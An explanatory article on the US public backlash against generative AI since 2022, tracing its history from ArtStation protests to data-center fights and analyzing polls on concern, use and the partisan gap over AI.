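# The public backlash against generative AI and the polarization of the debate

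## What is the backlash against generative AI, and how did it begin?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, after training on large collections of existing work. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. The backlash is the opposition to generative AI that has grown since then in public opinion, consumer behavior, protest and politics, most visibly in the United States. Opposition counts as part of the backlash only if it is organized or widespread.

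"AI" on its own is an older and much looser term, which causes confusion. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) observe that public debate largely equates AI with chatbots, yet placards at anti-AI protests show killer robots and surveillance cameras alongside figures for chatbots' water use. The confusion can also benefit the industry. Executives promise that AI will help solve climate change, but the tools that help most, in Luccioni and LaCroix's account, are small predictive models for tasks such as climate modeling. The large language models behind chatbots use far more electricity and have done little for the climate so far.

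Some people act on their dislike of generative AI by refusing to use it or by obstructing its development. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era* describes web developers who trap the industry's data-collecting bots in endless mazes of pages, and artists who alter their files to damage any model trained on them. Researchers disagree about whether quiet refusal is political. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who avoid generative AI or take their art off searchable sites, treats non-use as a possible form of collective resistance. The researcher Blair Attard-Frost, whom Computer Weekly interviewed, is stricter, and counts opting out for reasons of privacy or personal ethics as political only if it is part of a wider effort to change how institutions govern AI.

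Legislators have joined in too, introducing more than 1,000 AI bills in US states in 2025, although a bill to regulate AI is not necessarily hostile to it. The backlash at its most extreme includes harassment and violence. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Some of the people harassed had no part in building AI. Luccioni and LaCroix describe amateur detectives who search published books for signs of machine writing, and authors, disproportionately Black or from other nonwhite groups, who lost book deals or jobs on suspicion alone.

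*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, argues that the backlash is the work of a loud minority and that most people are quietly adopting the technology. It relies partly on research showing that a small share of Twitter users writes most of the posts, and partly on international surveys in which optimism about AI has risen slightly. The Twitter research is a good reason to distrust comment sections, but it doesn't show what the other users think, and an average across dozens of countries can hide a decline in one of them. Adoption is also weak evidence of approval. The economist Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, points out that many employers now require their staff to use AI, and that Google has built it into its search engine without offering a way to opt out.

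### The complaints

Many people fear that AI will take their jobs, and some of the warnings come from the industry itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. US employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. It is harder to establish how many of those jobs AI has replaced. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that AI may be an excuse for companies that wanted to cut staff anyway.

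Artists and writers object that, before releasing any product, developers copied their work from the internet to train models, often without asking or paying. Whether copyright law permits this remains contested. Diehl suggests in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* that people most resent that the companies took the work and then announced that their products might replace the people who had made it.

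"Slop" is a pejorative for low-quality AI-generated material published in bulk. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what social media users mean by the word, found that posters worried not only about bad quality but also that slop would put people out of work, crowd out genuine creators and make information less reliable. Estimates of its extent vary with what analysts count. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports an analysis which found that the share of online articles, blog posts and listicles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year. Neither figure strictly measures slop, because neither takes quality into account.

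Other critics worry about learning and relationships. Universities fear that students will hand in work they did not do, but Luccioni and LaCroix also blame the universities for promoting AI across the curriculum while punishing students who use it. Plaintiffs have sued over several deaths, including those of teenagers, that they blame on chatbots. Nolan finds that people who grew up with social media are wary of another addiction. The evidence is mixed, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite research in which early fears about AI companions often proved exaggerated.

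Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and they need large amounts of electricity and often water. Neighbors complain of noise, rising power bills, and tax breaks for sites that offer few permanent jobs. The complaints about energy seem better supported than those about water. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied heavily on its own gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 site, and the pollution led to protests and legal action. Most AI data centers may use less water than early estimates suggested, as Nolan acknowledges, but some have damaged local supplies.

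Other critics object to how the gains from AI are distributed. In *The growing AI backlash*, Marcus, a longtime critic of the technology, accuses the industry's leaders of wanting to privatize almost all the gains and leave the costs to everyone else. He grants that generative AI has clear value in coding. The objection about wealth does not depend on the software being bad, and better software might well strengthen it.

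The fear with the highest stakes is that people will lose control of AI, which could lead to human extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix think this fear helps AI companies, because investors will pay for a product powerful enough to end civilization, and talk of a future catastrophe distracts the public from power bills and copyright. They may be right about who profits, but that does not show that the danger is imaginary, and they acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued the same warning.

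Many people hold several of these complaints at once, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the others, and some are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks chatbots are too unreliable to be useful has little reason to fear that they will soon take over the world. People can also dislike the same tool for different reasons. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of social networks that no single company controls, considers an AI tool that builds custom feeds. One user might object to depending on a big AI company, another to how the tool gathers data, and a third might see no need for it because older tools already do the job. Fixing the data problem would address only the second objection.

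### From ArtStation to the data centers

People opposed machines long before computers existed. The English textile workers who were first called Luddites were selective about which machines they destroyed, though "Luddite" is now shorthand for anyone who refuses new technology without thinking. On 10 November 1811, as the historian Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they broke into a hosier's house near Nottingham and destroyed the wide knitting frames, which let employers replace men with cheaper female labor, but left the standard frames alone. The popular image still has some basis, since Luddites in Yorkshire and Lancashire did attack shearing frames and power looms, which threatened skilled trades.

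The present backlash started with artists. Image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E, which turn written descriptions into pictures, became popular during 2022, and in early December their output began to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, a portfolio site for game and film artists. Users responded by uploading a crossed-out "AI" sign to their portfolios. Within a week they had posted it thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. Moderators removed the signs, and users put them back. By 16 December ArtStation had added a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to keep their work out of AI systems. Few were satisfied, because they had to tag each work separately and anything untagged stayed available. The company explained that it did not want to become "a gatekeeper" that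 held back AI research.

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 shifted the argument from images on a website to employment contracts. Screenwriters went on strike in May and actors in July, and both unions wanted limits on the studios' use of AI. WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?*, dates the surge of opposition from creative workers to the writers' strike and says it accelerated with the copyright lawsuits that followed. The term "slop" came into wide use during 2024, and with it came a complaint that people who had never drawn or written for a living could share.

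Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk attended Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Talking Points Memo's later essay *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* opens with a photograph of them and suggests that AI has become a symbol of a society where a few "tech lords" make all the big decisions. The essay presents this as an impression from recent polls, and concedes that an explanation can make sense without being what actually moves the public.

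In April of that year Duolingo, the language-learning company, announced that it would become "AI-first". It would gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could handle, and would add staff only where a team could not automate more of its work. Angry comments filled its social media accounts. The top comment under a video in which a baby owl asked its mother for a cookie read "mama may I have real people running the company", Ivanova reports in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (2025). Duolingo temporarily took down all its posts on TikTok and Instagram, where it had more than ten million followers combined. In late May the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote that AI would not replace the company's employees. Von Ahn says he had not expected the backlash, Braun (2025) reports in *Duolingo's CEO outlined his plan to become an 'AI-first' company*.

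Ivanova compares this with Klarna, a payments company that had boasted of hiring no humans for a year and then started hiring again. Klarna's chief executive attributed the reversal to the lower quality of its chatbot, whereas Duolingo backed down after a public outcry.

By 2026 the most visible protests were about data centers. Local resistance had blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, according to Nolan, and cancellations reached a record in the first quarter of 2026. On 14 July New York became the first US state to enforce a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused construction for a year, according to a WIRED post that Drudge Retort carried under *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). Some of the anger was also directed at individuals. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief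 executive, and in May graduating students booed speakers who praised AI.

### Unpopular or polarized?

These events don't show whether Americans are divided over AI by party. Polarization means that the views of opposed groups move further apart, and a technology can become very unpopular without it. The simplest measure for a single poll question is the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer.

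AI can be unpopular without opinion about it being polarized. Imagine a country with two parties of equal size, where 60% of each party dislikes AI. The party gap is zero. Now suppose that 80% of one party and 40% of the other dislike it. Average dislike is still 60%, but the party gap is 40 points, and a candidate would face quite different voters. Real figures can be much closer to the first case. In a May 2026 poll that Axios cites, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of nine points. A single poll can show only the size of a gap, and showing that it is growing takes at least two polls, some time apart.

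Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side, however near or far apart the two sides' opinions are. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measure. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the opposing party's score from that of the respondent's own party. The average difference rose from about 23 points in 1978 to 41 in 2016, mainly because people felt colder toward the other party. Similarly, two people could agree on nearly every rule for AI and still despise each other because one uses chatbots and the other refuses to.

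A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about which position is theirs. For example, Republicans became more likely than Democrats to worry about the US budget deficit when Barack Obama took office, and the pattern began to reverse under Donald Trump (LSE, 2019). Supporters do not always follow, and clear information about a policy can weaken a cue's effect, according to an experiment that NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarizes.

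Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Good Authority explains that it is relative because people have limited time and attention. A voter can detest AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, so a poll that finds widespread dislike of AI does not by itself predict how people will vote.

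## How negative is public opinion of AI?

About half of American adults are more worried than hopeful about AI, and few feel the reverse. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked people each year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, up from 37% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the same period. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

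| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause but doesn't prove it. Since then the national figure has barely moved, because opposite changes in two age groups have roughly canceled out. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, with a small dip in 2024, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share who were mainly concerned was 19 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest in 2023, but only four points higher in 2026. Each age group is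 only part of the sample, so a change of two or three points may be sampling error, but changes of 12 or 13 points are unlikely to be.

On this measure, young adults keep turning further against AI, but Americans as a whole do not. A different survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among the young.

Expectations about jobs have worsened more recently. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger rise in less time, with the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities growing from 56% in April 2025 to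 70% in March 2026. Fears about jobs can grow while the general measure stays flat, partly because Pew's general question offers only three answers. Someone who was already more concerned than excited gives the same answer even after becoming much more concerned.

### How the wording changes the result

Survey answers can shift a lot with the wording of the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents to see how much wording matters for AI. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

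All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the lead varied widely, depending largely on whether people could choose a middle answer. In Pew's June survey, 37% chose the middle answer, and concern beat excitement by nearly six to one. Quinnipiac's March question offered only two answers, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% said it would do more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. This suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would lean toward AI if they had to pick a side. However, the questions also differ in subject, since Pew asked how people feel about AI and Quinnipiac asked about its effects. A clean test would ask everyone in a single sample the same question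 but offer a middle answer to only a random half.

When polls ask about concern and excitement separately, some people report both. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew's 9% counts only people who are more excited than concerned, and many more than that are excited to some degree. But only 6% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very excited, while 38% were very concerned. An Ipsos survey in Roser's comparison found a similar imbalance, with 17% calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good".

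Some people have no opinion to report. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys about AI, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes interviews with researchers, that close to a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some questions about AI when the survey offers it. A survey without that option pushes them into one of the other answers. Roser also points out that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than just AI. The possible answers were the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend, but the change in wording could explain a little of the rise since 2021.

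Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* similarly found that 42% expected a negative effect on the United States over the next decade and 17% a positive one. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority call AI's effect on society today mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. Opinion also varies by field. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education and 27% more good than harm, but Americans divided almost evenly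 on health care, 45% to 43%.

Most respondents think AI is moving too fast, and this result depends little on how the question is worded. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. It found that 64% thought it too fast, 8% too slow, and a quarter about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Pew's February survey, which also offered "not sure" as an answer, 63% said too fast and 2% too slow. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll of registered voters in which six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and a May poll by YouGov (2026) put the share at 71%.

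Thinking that AI is moving too fast is a milder position than disliking it, since someone who uses a chatbot every day and expects great things from AI could still want more time to prepare. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September follow-up to its March release, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it, along with optimism about what AI can do for science.

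Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" can mean a very small one. The pollsters did not ask how likely people thought it was, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned because the stakes are so high. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

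### More use without more approval

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew, and about a quarter of adults now use them every day. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. This change probably doesn't exaggerate the growth, because the older question would also have counted people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up.

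Americans' opinion of AI has not improved as more of them have used it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Pew's data, use grew by about half between 2024 and 2026, but concern stayed almost the same.

Some young adults use chatbots and also expect AI to have a negative effect on society. According to the full version of Pew's February report, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect a negative effect, so at least 14% must do both, and the true overlap is probably larger. The figures for all adults don't show this overlap on their own, because the 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect a negative effect add up to less than 100%.

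Groups that use chatbots heavily also differ in their views of AI. Asian Americans use chatbots more than any other racial or ethnic group in the survey, at 70%, and are the only one in which more people expect AI to help them personally than to harm them. Adults under 30 use chatbots nearly as much but are the most pessimistic age group. Knowing more about AI seems to increase both concern and excitement. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Excitement was also more common in the first group, at 44% compared with 12%.

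Pressure from employers is another explanation for why people use AI and resent it, but probably not the main one. Krugman observes that many companies now require their staff to use AI, and Pew finds that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work. But if work were the main cause, use at work should have grown much faster than use at home. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45%, while the share who never used it in their private lives fell by the same 13 points, from 51% to 38%. Some of the private use may be a habit people picked up at work, but one adult in five asks a chatbot for medical advice, which employers don't require.

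People who don't want chatbots also seem able to avoid them. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and about seven in ten think they are unlikely to start within a year. AI in other products is harder to avoid. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, and some of them presumably never wanted the summaries. That may add to the irritation, but it can't explain the growth in chatbot use, which Pew measures separately.

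A better explanation is that people gain from their own use of AI and worry about everyone else's, so they can consistently use it and wish it had never been invented. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so around six in ten users see a benefit. The costs they fear mostly come from what others do with AI, and one person's refusal would hardly reduce them. An office worker who gives up ChatGPT loses the time it saves, while companies that plan to cut staff will go ahead anyway.

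Answers about jobs fit this explanation well. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found a similar level and increase, with 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Part of the gap between national and personal expectations may have nothing to do with AI, since people tend to rate their own prospects above the country's on many subjects.

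The explanation that people see AI as good for them and bad for society is incomplete, since Pew found that more people expect AI to harm them than to benefit them. This may be because Pew asked about the next 20 years, whereas AI is helping with productivity now. Someone who saves an hour with a chatbot this week could still lose their job to it in 2035. People can also use AI without trusting it much. Half of Americans have used it for research, but only 21% think they can trust what it tells them most or almost all of the time.

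### Why AI is seldom a top issue

Very few voters name AI when asked what matters most to them. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked registered voters, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Fewer than 4% named AI. Economic issues came first with 29%, and about half of those voters mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics followed with 9%, immigration with 7% and health care with 5%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that shortly before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

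Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues. By comparison, 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among them.

Polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm led by the data analyst David Shor, found that AI was rapidly becoming more important to voters and already mattered more to them than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. This is compatible with Pew's survey, because none of those three issues reached 4% there either. AI could have overtaken all three and still matter far less to voters than grocery prices.

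It is hard to say exactly how fast the issue has grown, because a rise from 1% to 3%, though large in relative terms, would not put AI on Pew's main list. Awareness is easier to track. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% by February 2026. People have to hear about an issue before it can affect their vote, but hearing a lot about it doesn't mean it will.

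Voters can strongly dislike AI without naming it as the most important issue, because that question allows only one answer. Most people also expect the harm from AI to come later, whereas expenses like rent are immediate. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 21% of Americans said AI affected their daily lives a lot, and nearly half said it affected them only a little or not at all. Open-ended questions may also undercount concern about AI, since someone afraid of losing a job to a chatbot might well answer "the economy".

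Voters who do care about AI also have trouble choosing between the parties on that basis. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure among 12 policy areas. The budget deficit was second at 33%. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. An issue like this can stay unimportant in elections for a long time, but it could quickly become important if one party took a position that voters recognized and liked.

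### Other countries

The American public is among the more pessimistic about AI. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a Gallup study of 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in all but three. The worsening of opinion since 2022 is therefore not a worldwide reaction to the technology.

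The Gallup study also found the American puzzle when comparing countries. People in wealthy countries where many use AI daily tended to be more afraid of its future effects, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This doesn't show that using AI makes people fear it, because rich countries also have more of the office jobs that chatbots might take over, and people who already live comfortably may see more to lose than to gain.

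Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. This is mainly a problem for international comparisons, because the tendency is stronger in some cultures than in others. Ipsos, for example, has asked people whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and 63% agreed with that one in the United States, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* A difference of a few points between two countries may therefore reflect how readily people agree with pollsters, although this is unlikely to explain a gap between whole continents. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that the public in both the United States and Britain may be more concerned than optimistic, and warns against assuming that the same is true elsewhere.

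It is still unclear whether AI also divides political parties outside the United States. Ipsos and Gallup compare national averages, which do not show differences between parties. Finding out would require asking the same question of each party's supporters in several countries. Any gap might differ from the American one, in which the left is more worried than the right.

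## Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI?

Democrats are now moderately more negative about AI than Republicans, but a few years ago Republicans were the more negative party. According to Tech Brew (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats in 2021 and 2023 to tell Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were about equal, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Pew Research Center reports that Democrats became the more worried party in 2026. They were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (75% to 68%).

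That seven-point gap over jobs is small but probably real. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample of its June 2026 survey. For the difference between two groups that each make up half the sample, the margin is a little under four points. Pew also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. Leaners tend to hold milder views than committed partisans, so a pollster who treats independents as a separate group may find wider gaps between the parties.

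The parties began moving in opposite directions only after 2023. Concern about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 among Democrats and by a similar amount among Republicans, so the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have alarmed both parties about equally. Over the next two years the gap closed, mainly because Republican concern fell nine points, from 59% to 50%, while Democratic concern rose another five.

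Opinion on this question became less polarized until the middle of 2025. Tech Brew called the result "a rare consensus" at the time, but it may have been a coincidence of timing. The 2026 results suggest that concern was rising in one party and falling in the other, and that the survey found almost perfect agreement because it was taken when the two were about equal.

### Confidence in the government

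Democrats and Republicans can swap positions without the national average showing it. The clearest example is confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentage of people who had little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
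| 2024 | 70 | 54 | 62 |
| February 2026 | 61 | 74 | 67 |

In 2024 Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats by 16 points. By February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points, a swing of 29. Doubt had fallen by nine points among Republicans and risen by 20 among Democrats. Because these changes largely canceled out, the national figure rose by only five points, close to the average rise of between five and six expected if the parties are about the same size. The national figures alone therefore show a slight loss of confidence but not the reversal between the parties.

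The obvious explanation is the change of government. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The reversal almost disappears when the same four numbers are grouped by who held the White House. Among supporters of the president's party, the share without confidence was 54% in 2024 (Democrats) and 61% in 2026 (Republicans). Among supporters of the other party, it was 70% in 2024 (Republicans) and 74% in 2026 (Democrats). The president's opponents were therefore more doubtful in both years, by 16 points in 2024 and 13 points in 2026. Doubt still rose by four to seven points on both sides, and on these figures, worries about AI itself can explain no more than that rise.

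Two surveys can't prove that the change of president caused the swing, but other evidence also suggests it did. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The question was worded slightly differently in 2024, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but Democrats were already the more doubtful party by 18 points. A change in the technology seems unlikely to have reversed the parties so quickly.

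In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans. Only 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to do so. China was distrusted by 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Responses depended on which government people were asked about. If the answers mainly expressed fear of AI, the more fearful party should have trusted every regulator less than the other party did.

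A Democrat could want strict rules for AI but doubt that the Trump administration would write or enforce them, so the 74% should not be read as opposition to regulation. A Republican could have confidence in the administration because it prefers fewer rules.

The change of president explains answers to the question about concern less well. If people worried more when the other party was in power, Democrats should have been about 15 points more concerned than Republicans by June 2025, when Trump had been president for five months. The difference was one point. Pew's question about concern doesn't mention the government, so people's answers may have taken longer to change, or something other than the presidency may have changed them. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Axios (2026), which reports a similar divergence in how the parties rate AI companies, points out that AI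 advanced faster over the same two years in which the presidency changed parties.

### The gap in October 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from a poll by ABC News and The Washington Post with Ipsos, conducted shortly before the midterm elections. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 51% calling it good and 47% bad. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose each answer.

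| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63 | 58 | 47 | 16 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66 | 57 | 36 | 30 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68 | 63 | 55 | 13 |

The parties differ most about inequality, which they argued about long before AI, so many respondents were probably applying their general view of the economy. Similar majorities of richer and poorer Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. The parties agreed on some other dangers, with majorities of both seeing a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

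Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about whether AI was good for them personally. Among Republicans, 57% thought it was good, while 55% of Democrats thought it was bad. Independents split 50% to 49%. The gap between the parties is a little surprising, because Democrats use AI more at work.

Age explains little of the 16-point gap between the parties. The Democratic Party has more young supporters, and young people are more negative about AI. But the difference between age groups is only 12 points, with 65% of adults under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Even if the share of under-30s were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of over-40s 20 points lower, age would account for only two or three points of the gap.

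Other polls suggest that the parties differ more in how strongly they hold their views on AI than in what those views are. In a May 2026 survey by YouGov (2026), 48% of Democrats thought it very unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone, compared with 31% of Republicans. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought it either slightly or very unlikely. The gap was wider in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Counting only the "very" answers can make two groups look further apart than they are.

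The gap between the parties was also smaller when pollsters asked what people expected than when they asked what worried them. Democrats and Republicans were seven points apart when Pew asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI* reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about losing jobs to AI, a gap of 14 points. People who expect the same number of layoffs can differ in how much they worry about them, perhaps because some are more confident of finding other work.

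### Why a 2025 survey found no divide

A large academic survey from a year earlier seems to contradict these results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". They found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans put AI in the top two categories of risk for society, a difference small enough to be chance. Similarly, 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans chose the top two categories for expected benefit. Age mattered much more than party, since 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 saw a high level of risk, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

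The questions differ from those in the ABC poll in ways that could affect the answers. Eom and colleagues first described AI to respondents, mentioning self-driving cars, music recommendations and medical research, which may have drawn attention away from chatbots and the companies that sell them. They also offered "somewhat risky" and "somewhat beneficial" as middle answers, and half of respondents chose "somewhat beneficial". ABC's respondents had to call AI either good or bad, and people with no firm opinion may follow their party's view when they have to choose.

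Timing probably explains most of the difference between the surveys. Pew also found the parties about equally worried in June 2025, with a different sample and question, so the Wisconsin result is unlikely to be due to wording. The surveys that show Democrats as more worried about AI in general all date from 2026. Opinion about the government's handling of AI had reversed by March 2025, and opinion about the technology itself seems to have followed about a year later.

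Eom and colleagues found some differences between the parties over who pays for AI research. Among Democrats, 54.3% supported federal funding, compared with 44.6% of Republicans, a gap of almost ten points. For industry funding, the gap was only four points, 56.7% to 52.7%. Democrats were more supportive of federal funding even though a Republican administration would have been spending the money. People who had more trust in science as an institution were also far more likely to support federal funding, so the party gap probably has as much to do with attitudes toward science and government spending as with AI.

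### What the parties agree on

Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, and the parties were only nine points apart on this in May 2026. They may agree more about AI's pace than about its risks or benefits because objecting to the pace is a milder complaint.

Support for regulating AI also crosses party lines. Tech Brew lists three other sources with this finding: a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, a YouGov poll for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and research by the AI Policy Institute. All three date from 2025 or earlier, before Democrats became the more worried party, so they aren't evidence that the agreement has lasted.

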